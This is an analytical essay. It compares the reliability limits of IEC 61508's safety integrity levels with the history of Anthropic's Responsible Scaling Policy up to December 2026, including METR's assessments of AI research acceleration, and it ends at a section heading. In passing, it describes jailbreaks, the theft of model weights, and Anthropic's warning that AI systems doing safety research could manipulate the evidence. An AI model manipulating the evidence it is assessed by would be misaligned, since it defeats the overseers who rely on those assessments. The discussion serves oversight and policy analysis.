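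Those versions were fairly unreliable, and one could object that better ones might fail independently. Although experiments can disprove independence in mediocre software, Butler and Finelli reply that no feasible experiment could establish it in excellent software. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and all of them share a fault that appears once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years and would probably never see the shared fault. They might then assume independence and calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 300 times lower than the true rate.

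A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* of its previous projects, and an observer began with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next project succeeds at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. "Success" here means that the product met its reliability requirement, which is seldom known when the requirement is very demanding.

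Redmill argues that good development processes do not necessarily achieve the SIL, and that if they did, nobody could prove it. This argument weakens the part of a SIL 4 claim that rests on following the prescribed methods. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 7 of IEC 61508 recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing, while Part 3 highly recommends such testing for validating software at SIL 4.

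### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were concerned with global catastrophes, but their reasoning applies to any very small probability. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, the figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

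Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The risk of disaster from a flaw is then one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the expert's figure. Making the expert's calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide flaws into mistakes of theory, modelling and calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

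The report that cleared the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, is a closer parallel to a safety assessment. It drew on an analysis of about 30 steps that put the risk of one kind of catastrophe below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. The machine had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument had overlooked the fact that people can only observe a universe in which their planet has survived so far, which makes survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected estimate was even lower, but it depended on further assumptions that could also be wrong.

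Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an ordinary probability can mean the risk is lower than the estimate as well as higher. But when the estimate is already one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, so nearly any other value would raise the total. They also say that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt, because both arguments would have to fail. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider was stronger because it had three arguments about black holes, each of which mattered only if the earlier ones were mistaken.

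Ord and colleagues had to guess how likely a disaster is if the argument fails. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, asked what one could claim without guessing. Their expert says only that the PFD is below *y* and that there is a probability *x* that this is wrong. The most pessimistic reading is that the PFD is exactly *y* if the expert is right and that the function fails every time if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most:

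*y* × (1 − *x*) + 1 × *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

The expert can never claim a PFD smaller than the doubt.

| Claimed PFD (*y*) | Provable bound with 1% doubt | Provable bound with 0.1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1 in 91 | 1 in 500 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 99 | 1 in 909 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 | 1 in 990 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

An expert with 1% doubt about a claimed probability of failure on demand (PFD) gains almost nothing by improving the claim from one in 10,000 to one in a billion. To support a PFD of 10⁻³ from a claim of 10⁻⁴, the expert needs 99.91% confidence in the claim. Supporting the SIL 4 bound of 10⁻⁵ from a claim of 10⁻⁶ would take 99.9991% confidence.

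Bishop and colleagues regard this result as too pessimistic to be useful on its own, but it improves quickly with tests. If an expert is 99% confident that a PFD is below 0.0005, the provable bound is about 1 in 95 before any testing and about 1 in 1,700 after 50 failure-free demands. The bound improves because a function that has worked 50 times in a row cannot be one that fails every time, which was the worst case.

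The same method can be applied to a claim of 10⁻⁵ with far fewer than 460,000 demands, but it relies on prior confidence that the tests do little to justify. With 99% prior confidence, about 400 failure-free demands bring the bound to roughly 1 in 52,000. If that confidence came only from the developers' record, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would require 98 earlier systems, all of which had actually met 10⁻⁵. The tests must also represent real demands accurately. The design and the tests could share a mistaken picture of the plant, which passing more tests would not reveal.

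### The limits nuclear regulators set

The builders of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England met this problem in the early 1990s. As Bishop and colleagues recount, the software-based emergency shutdown system had a required PFD of 10⁻⁴, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure with enough confidence. The station also had a simpler hardware protection system, for which the owners could make a stronger claim. After a review of the whole plant, the regulators accepted 10⁻³ for the software, and the hardware system took on the rest of the risk reduction. The figure changed because of what people could demonstrate, not because the software had become worse. Extensive tests later supported 10⁻³ with high confidence.

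*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives 10⁻⁴ as the lowest PFD that can justifiably be claimed for any single computer-based safety system with current techniques. Littlewood and Strigini reported the same figure from a draft British guide of 1991, so the limit has not changed in three decades, despite progress in software. It is ten times higher than the bound in IEC 61508 and falls where SIL 4 begins. ONR may accept a lower figure if software engineering advances, but would want to assess the case for it.

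ONR starts from a PFD of about 0.3, and an operator needs a robust justification to claim anything better, including 10⁻⁴. The developer has to demonstrate excellent production, and people independent of the supplier have to examine and test the result. If a nuclear plant needs several different systems for its most important safety functions and one uses a computer, at least one other should not. ONR treats chips configured with a programming-like language the same way as software, because they are about as complex.

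Regulators elsewhere take a similar view of the evidence, though not necessarily of the number. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software represents bodies from nine countries, including China, Germany and South Korea. They agree that testing the finished code is not enough to assess such software, and they also want evidence about the development process and the staff's competence. They say their positions still apply to artificial intelligence that a nuclear plant might use.

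Requirements for whole plants have become stricter. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 review, Sizewell B's protection as a whole needed a PFD of 10⁻⁷, while the proposed British version of the EPR, a newer reactor design, needed 10⁻⁹. If one computer-based system can be credited with a PFD no lower than 10⁻⁴, other systems must reduce the probability of failure by a further factor of 100,000, and they must not share its causes of failure.

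### Aviation's billion hours

Civil aviation appears to contradict these limits, because airliners rely on a great deal of software and must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini trace this figure to an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration and consider it a sensible goal. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft has several critical systems, so a much weaker target for each would make accidents too common.

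The 10⁻⁹ requirement therefore follows from the size of the fleet and the harm that people will tolerate. Demonstrating that an aircraft meets it is a separate problem. The figure covered hardware and excluded software faults. DO-178, the industry's software guidelines, stated that the available methods could not give enough confidence in numerical estimates, so it set no numerical requirement. Software certification depended on good development practice and documentation.

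Littlewood and Strigini objected that the authorities demanded a very low failure probability and then, since nobody could prove it had been achieved, accepted an inadequate substitute. Butler and Finelli thought the only choices were to relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach or to give up on measuring, and they liked neither. Some defenders of the aviation approach argue instead that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, the authorities were right to certify software without asking for a demonstration.

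A good service record is real evidence of an aircraft's safety, but it takes years to build up. A 10% chance of a failure at 10⁻⁹ per hour implies about 100 million flying hours for the fleet of 1,000. If the fleet had no catastrophic failures in those 30 years, its record would support a failure rate no higher than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 95% confidence, which is 30 times the target rate. The record would also apply only as long as the software and flying conditions stayed the same. It may justify trust in an established design, but the authorities have to approve a new design before it carries any passengers.

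In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. He concedes that this will probably not be practical in every case, so a standard is unlikely to require it. He worries that developers who merely follow the standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk. His argument is broadly consistent with the testing arithmetic, since a PFD of 10⁻³ is measurable and a developer who could measure it has little excuse not to.

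### What simple hardware and proofs can change

IEC allows that simple systems may do better than its bound. Redmill explains that if a device consists of simple parts with known fault histories, in a simple arrangement, engineers can credibly calculate its worst-case failure rate. Such a device is also much less likely to contain an undiscovered design mistake. Littlewood and Strigini contrast a thermostat that uses a bending metal strip with one that runs software, but they warn that replacing software with hardware gains little if the hardware has to do an equally complicated job.

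Simplicity raises the claim limit without necessarily making the device more reliable. A relief valve is very simple, but Foord and colleagues still found it hard to get more than SIL 2 performance from one. Valves stick and corrode, but engineers know roughly how often this happens, so they can defend the modest figure they claim.

Formal proof addresses the problem of testing more directly. Engineers prove mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input. If the proof is sound, they don't need 460,000 trials to establish that property.

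In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem where this was true yet. By 2011, they found that the tools had improved and that engineers had more experience using them.

One of the two weaknesses they had seen in proofs was that people and proof software make mistakes, but they expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. Ord and colleagues distinguish three kinds of flaw, and a computer-checked proof removes most of the doubt about one of them, calculation.

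A proof still depends on a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. If someone writes the wrong pressure into the specification for a shut-off function, the code could be provably free of memory errors and provably match the specification, yet still close the valve at the wrong pressure every time.

Developers can be equally wrong about how their software depends on its surroundings. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who had tried to avoid any dependence on satellite navigation signals and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A proof based on the developers' assumption would not have revealed the dependence.

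Proofs can nevertheless raise a claim limit. In the basic calculation by Bishop and colleagues, no number of successful tests lets an expert claim a PFD below the original *y*. The limit disappears if the expert assigns some probability, however small, to the software having no faults, because each success then raises that probability. A proof is good evidence for that belief, at least for simple software. In their example with a 90% prior belief that the software has no faults, the expert can eventually claim a PFD of one tenth of *y*. But nobody seems to have had a good estimate of how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people did not collect data on this.

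### Why four levels

The number of levels is largely a convention. IEC could have divided the range from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵ into two levels or eight without changing what any function can do. Redmill compares IEC 61508 with a British car industry guideline that used five levels, from 0 to 4, based on how hard it would be to control the vehicle after a failure. The guideline gave the acceptable failure rate for each level only in words, such as "extremely improbable", because its authors did not think anyone could measure such low rates for software with confidence.

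Where the scale ends has more to do with evidence, at least for functions that face rare demands. By a PFD of 10⁻⁵, testing takes years rather than months, and even slight doubts about the argument outweigh the claimed figure. But nothing in the arithmetic changes suddenly there, and ONR stops at 10⁻⁴ on much the same evidence. Littlewood and Strigini say that other writers often wrongly credit them with proposing a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They call it absurd to apply one limit to every system, since the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required. Bishop and colleagues point out that IEC 61508 does not state how confident anyone should be that a function has reached its SIL.

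For continuous functions, testing cannot come close to demonstrating the strictest failure rates on the scale. Redmill explains that the hourly figures are the per-demand figures divided by 10,000, assuming one demand a year and roughly 10,000 hours in a year. The bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore comes from a conversion, not from separate evidence about continuous systems. Demonstrating even 10⁻⁶ per hour, the strict end of SIL 1, takes 4.6 million failure-free hours at 99% confidence, or 525 years with one copy of the system. Redmill treats the stricter hourly figures as targets that determine how rigorously developers must work.

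IEC could add a SIL 5 for PFDs between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. To show by testing alone that a function met the 10⁻⁶ limit, engineers would need 4.6 million realistic demands without a failure. If they relied on an argument instead, and had to assume that the function would fail if the argument were wrong, the chance of the argument being wrong would have to be below one in a million. They could conceivably manage this for a very simple device with a long service record, but not for the programmable systems that IEC had in mind when it set the bound.

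## How Anthropic left its upper levels undefined and then replaced them

The IEC made SIL 4 the top of its scale in the 1990s and has not added a higher level since. Anthropic left the upper levels of its own scale undefined in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and expected to define them as it learned more. In February 2026, Anthropic explained that it had done this intentionally because the right safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify. By then it had decided to stop defining levels in advance.

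### Four ways to leave a top level open

In 2023, Anthropic had not defined what a model would have to be able to do to reach ASL-5. Nobody can test a model against a level that has no threshold, so such a level never triggers any action.

A developer can also set a threshold before deciding which safeguards it requires. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It listed this among the thresholds that would require more than ASL-3 protection. Eleven months later, it still described ASL-4 and higher levels as "largely undefined". If a model had crossed the threshold in the meantime, Anthropic would have had little written guidance on which safeguards to add to those of ASL-3.

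Anthropic said in 2026 that the strongest protections in its earlier policy "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". Its main example was SL5, a security standard that the US research organisation RAND has clearly defined.

Finally, a developer may have to argue that its model is safe without a fixed standard for the argument. Anthropic adopted this approach in version 3.0 of its policy. The approach includes a threshold and a goal, and the goal may be very demanding, but somebody has to judge whether the argument succeeds.

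### The promise to define the next level

In 2023, Anthropic set a deadline for filling in each undefined level. It later summarized this as a promise to "define ASL-N+1 evaluations by the time we develop ASL-N models". Under this rule, ASL-4 could stay undefined until the company had an ASL-3 model, but the tests for ASL-4 had to exist by then.

Anthropic rewrote much of the policy in October 2024, after a year of using it. The original version had made autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, a trigger for stricter safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the abilities it had first described did not need ASL-3 protection, and made them a reason for further testing instead. It also dropped a required safety margin, corresponding to a sixfold increase in scale, which was meant to make the tests give warning well before a model became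 dangerous. Anthropic admitted that it could not predict such margins with confidence. Version 2.0 also stated the ASL-3 safeguards as results to achieve instead of detailed measures.

In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level. It said the promise made the policy needlessly complicated, since thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

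The reason supports abandoning the grouping, since a model's skills in biology and AI research need not rise together, and one may require new safeguards long before the other. But Anthropic could have kept the deadline, for example by promising to specify the safeguards for each threshold before a model came close to it. The new commitment required the company to review its thresholds but not to specify the next set of safeguards. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, two months after the change and at about the time the old promise would have required tests for ASL-4.

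That month, Anthropic also changed ASL-3, which it had already defined. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that for chemical and biological weapons, the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to bypass its restrictions) was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the change just as it had to meet the standard.

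| Version | Date | Main change affecting the upper levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Details ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promises to define each next level in time |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Separates thresholds from safeguards and states ASL-3 safeguards as results |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds thresholds beyond ASL-3 and drops the promise |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
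| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaces future levels with recommended arguments for safety |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the automated-research threshold and the company's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets an oversight trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the automated-research threshold again |

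Version 3.4 was still the current one when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

### Arguments in place of levels

The current policy has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research. For each, Anthropic sets out its own plans and, separately, its recommendations for the whole industry. It says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

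The threshold for new kinds of weapons shows how the recommendations work. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic recommends that the developer then make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model will make a catastrophic attack significantly more likely. It lists a few measures that such an argument will probably require, but the developer chooses the controls and has to show that they are enough.

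In Appendix B of version 3.4, Anthropic explains that it found a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid". That is a good reason to stop listing controls, since a list written in 2023 could easily require an outdated defence and omit a better one. But Anthropic had already dealt with most of this problem in 2024, when it began to state safeguards as results, which can bind a developer while leaving it free to choose its methods. Rigidity does not explain the larger change in 2026, which was that Anthropic no longer committed itself to achieving the results whatever its competitors did.

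Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. It would like third parties to eventually decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its board.

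British nuclear regulators also ask for an argument rather than a checklist, but an inspector judges the operator's case, and a published limit sets the highest reliability the operator can claim for any single computer-based system. Anthropic both writes and judges its own argument, and it has no such limit.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months to argue that the risks are acceptable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the February 2026 report that dealt with automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI research could accelerate substantially at an earlier stage.

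METR did not say that the model was dangerous. But a poor argument has no fixed consequence under the policy, because there is no standard for how good the argument has to be. The review had its effect because it was public.

### Ambiguous thresholds and slow governments

Anthropic gave three reasons for the 2026 rewrite. The first was that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

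The same thing happened with AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its first research threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

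The ambiguity is real, but it isn't a strong reason to give up fixed safeguards. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter protection, much as Lundteigen chooses the stricter SIL at a boundary. By Anthropic's own account, the ambiguity weakened its case for action by others, since a company unsure whether its model is dangerous can hardly persuade a whole industry to act. The rewrite also kept capability thresholds. Anthropic has revised the one for automated research twice since February and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

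The second reason was that governments acted slowly. Anthropic had hoped that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, the danger would be obvious and governments would help with safeguards that no company could provide alone. In February 2026 it wrote that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had yet to gain much support at the federal level. But it credited policies like its own with influencing laws in California, New York and the European Union. The research organisation GovAI takes the same view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

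Because governments move slowly, a company has reason not to promise what only they can deliver, but it can still write down what it would need from them. Anthropic's industry recommendations now do some of this. The upper levels were blank in 2023, so a government had nothing specific to adopt. The recommendations at least list the attackers to defend against and the harms to rule out. In this respect the upper end of the policy is better defined than it was, although Anthropic is less bound by it.

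### SL5, a standard nobody can meet

The third reason was that one company might be unable to achieve the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic's example comes from a RAND report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights has the model and can remove its restrictions. RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the institutions with the greatest hacking capabilities. Anthropic quotes the report's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community".

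SL5 is therefore a defined tier. RAND named the attacker and the result to achieve, so a developer can tell that it falls short. The nearest equivalent in IEC 61508 would be a single programmable function with a PFD of 10⁻⁶, a target that is easy to state but that nobody can justify claiming to meet. IEC excluded that target from its scale, so a designer who follows the standard has to look for risk reduction elsewhere. RAND kept SL5 on its scale, which gives researchers and governments a goal but doesn't settle what a developer should do with a dangerous model until someone achieves it.

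Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company does not treat as hard commitments, included launching "moonshot" projects to find unconventional ways to reach unprecedented levels of security. By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had launched the projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Starting this research does not mean that the company can now stop the attackers SL5 is designed for.

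The current recommendations stop one level lower. Anthropic expects developers to need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for both new kinds of weapons and automated research. For automated research, it also wants a strong argument that theft will not help even groups backed by the most powerful states cause a catastrophe. SL5 is meant to stop such a state if it makes stealing a model a top priority. Anthropic says the necessary security depends on which attackers remain outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Without such a regime, SL4 looks too weak to support the argument Anthropic wants.

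Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would betray the spirit of the policy. It deserves credit for that decision, because weak requirements for those levels would have misled everyone who relied on them. However, the old policy also required Anthropic to stop if it could not achieve a necessary safeguard, and to wait until it could. Anthropic now rejects stopping in most circumstances because less careful rivals might carry on. That argument depends on how competition affects the total risk.

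### How binding the old policy was

GovAI describes the promise to pause in the early versions as a commitment. On that reading, the company gave up something substantial in 2026.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views as an Anthropic employee, Karnofsky (2026) expected some readers to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

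This is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke a contract, but it also lowers the value of the original commitment and of any later one in the same form. A promise to stop at a dangerous level matters most when stopping is expensive and rivals are close, which is also when a company has most reason to revise it. The policy does make revision somewhat harder, since the board must approve each change and the company must publish it with a record of what changed.

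Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was more critical after reading the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concluded that the company would admit outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. He also read its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and noted its claim that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. If he is right, the threshold for automated research describes a capability the company is trying to build as well as a danger it is watching for.

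A month later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on its own, which went further than Mowshowitz had predicted. But models used only inside the company can still speed up AI research, so the pause does not settle his main objection.

### How fast is twice as fast?

The automated-research threshold became the first real test of the new approach. A company can cross it without having a model that replaces its researchers, if AI progress doubles in speed. Anthropic defines this as making as much progress in one year as it would have made in two years at the earlier rate. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms:

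normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

two normal years in one: 9 × 9 = 81

Doubling the rate of progress therefore means an 81-fold gain in a year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not count on its own, because doubling the input does not necessarily double the progress.

The new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. The trend must also be plausibly due to automation and seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that AI does not count if it only offsets other factors that slow progress, keeping the rate steady. The company can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting the doubling.

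METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best outside evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

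METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark results.

| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
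| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, a judgement it called substantially uncertain. It offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

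The threshold of two lies inside both the confidence interval and the wider range, so these figures do not show whether Anthropic had crossed it, but they make it hard to say confidently that it had not. Readers also cannot check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions.

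METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, examined what the company had reported in August. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. The public statement was true but did not show how close the figure was to two.

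Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had now crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her view and argues that the acceleration should have surprised nobody. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

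### The determination of 10 November

In the first version of its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic reached this conclusion from its expectations about later models and its general pace of progress, not from the observed abilities of the models it already had.

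Acting on an expectation gives a company more time to prepare, because benchmark scores reflect research that has already taken place and may reveal an acceleration too late. But it leaves outsiders with little to check. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

One day earlier, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since this one is about a single model and the other is about the company's rate of progress. But they make it unclear which duties now apply. Several duties in version 3.4 begin when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold, and in November the company had met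 the threshold without naming any model that had.

| Measure | Standing in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Outside review of Risk Reports that cover highly capable models and have significant redactions | Required |
| Delaying development or release | Required in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Ambitious research into stronger security | Company plan |
| Central records of all critical AI development, searched by AI for threats and misconduct | Company plan |
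| Systematic assessments of the models' behaviour and goals | Company plan |
| Internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than outside bounty hunters do | Company plan |
| Strong argument that state-backed groups and malicious insiders cannot use the models to cause a catastrophe | Recommendation for the industry |
| Strong argument that the models do not have dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves | Recommendation for the industry |

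An outside review requires Anthropic to give the report to at least one reviewer without conflicts of interest and ask for public comments within 30 days. This duty has not begun on a narrow reading, because no named model is highly capable, but it has on a broader reading, because Anthropic also lists outside review among its plans for the threshold itself. The difference will start to matter in practice with the next Risk Report, due by February 2027.

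The duty to delay applies in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic must match their protection. If Anthropic is in a close race with rivals whose safety work is weak or hidden, neither situation applies, and the policy lets Anthropic decide whether to delay.

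The recommendations for this threshold are among the most demanding in the policy. The argument about insiders, for example, has to cover the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. Anthropic also warns that by this stage AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence, so it calls for very high standards of proof. Such manipulation would be close to a common-cause failure, because a deceptive model could be both the source of the danger and the reason the assessment missed it. Anthropic's policy does not require any developer, including Anthropic, to meet these recommendations.

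Anthropic had completed part of its plan before the determination. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met its internal testing goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared the system with the bounty programmes it ran between April and September. The comparison covered the safeguards against biological weapons, whereas the plan for automated research refers to deployment safeguards in general.

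After the determination, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and the implications, and that more reports would follow. Its largest step came on 30 November, when it paused general releases. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the company's new measures voluntary and unilateral. He also proposed laws that would require risk assessments and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with ever less human involvement. Anthropic thus responded to the threshold mainly with steps that its policy allowed but did not clearly require.

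### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics led by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also wrote that the company had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

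The signatories disagree about much else. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster technological progress under the name Beff Jezos. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reported that Verdon and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had signed. The range of signatories is evidence of wide distrust of Anthropic, but not of agreement on what the company should do.

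The claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges is largely correct. It dropped the promise to define the next level in 2025, and in 2026 it made its commitment to delay depend on competitors. Whether it did so quietly is less clear. Anthropic announced the 2026 rewrite with a long public explanation of what had failed. It disclosed the 2025 change less prominently, in the policy's list of changes. On its website, it described version 2.1 as a minor update and mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced. Zinner likewise found no separate announcement of the November determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

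Amodei defended the company's strategy in his essay twelve days after the statement. He acknowledged many mistakes but thought the company's record supported its approach of building AI carefully and drawing competitors towards better practices. He denied that this meant rushing to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, with hardly any argument, that AI would go well if everyone did their jobs.

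Amodei wants AI development to slow down, but he still considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Version 3.4 has no threshold for that conclusion.

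## What other developers and governments require at the top tier

A developer that has not worked out the safeguards for its highest tier can adopt a default rule, promising to stop development or withhold the model if one reaches that tier before the safeguards are ready. Or it can leave the choice to its executives at the time. IEC 61508 effectively has a default rule, because a designer who needs more risk reduction than SIL 4 allows from a single function must find the rest elsewhere. Anthropic's early policies also had one, a promise to pause, but in 2026 the company made that promise conditional on its competitors.

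### OpenAI's Critical tier

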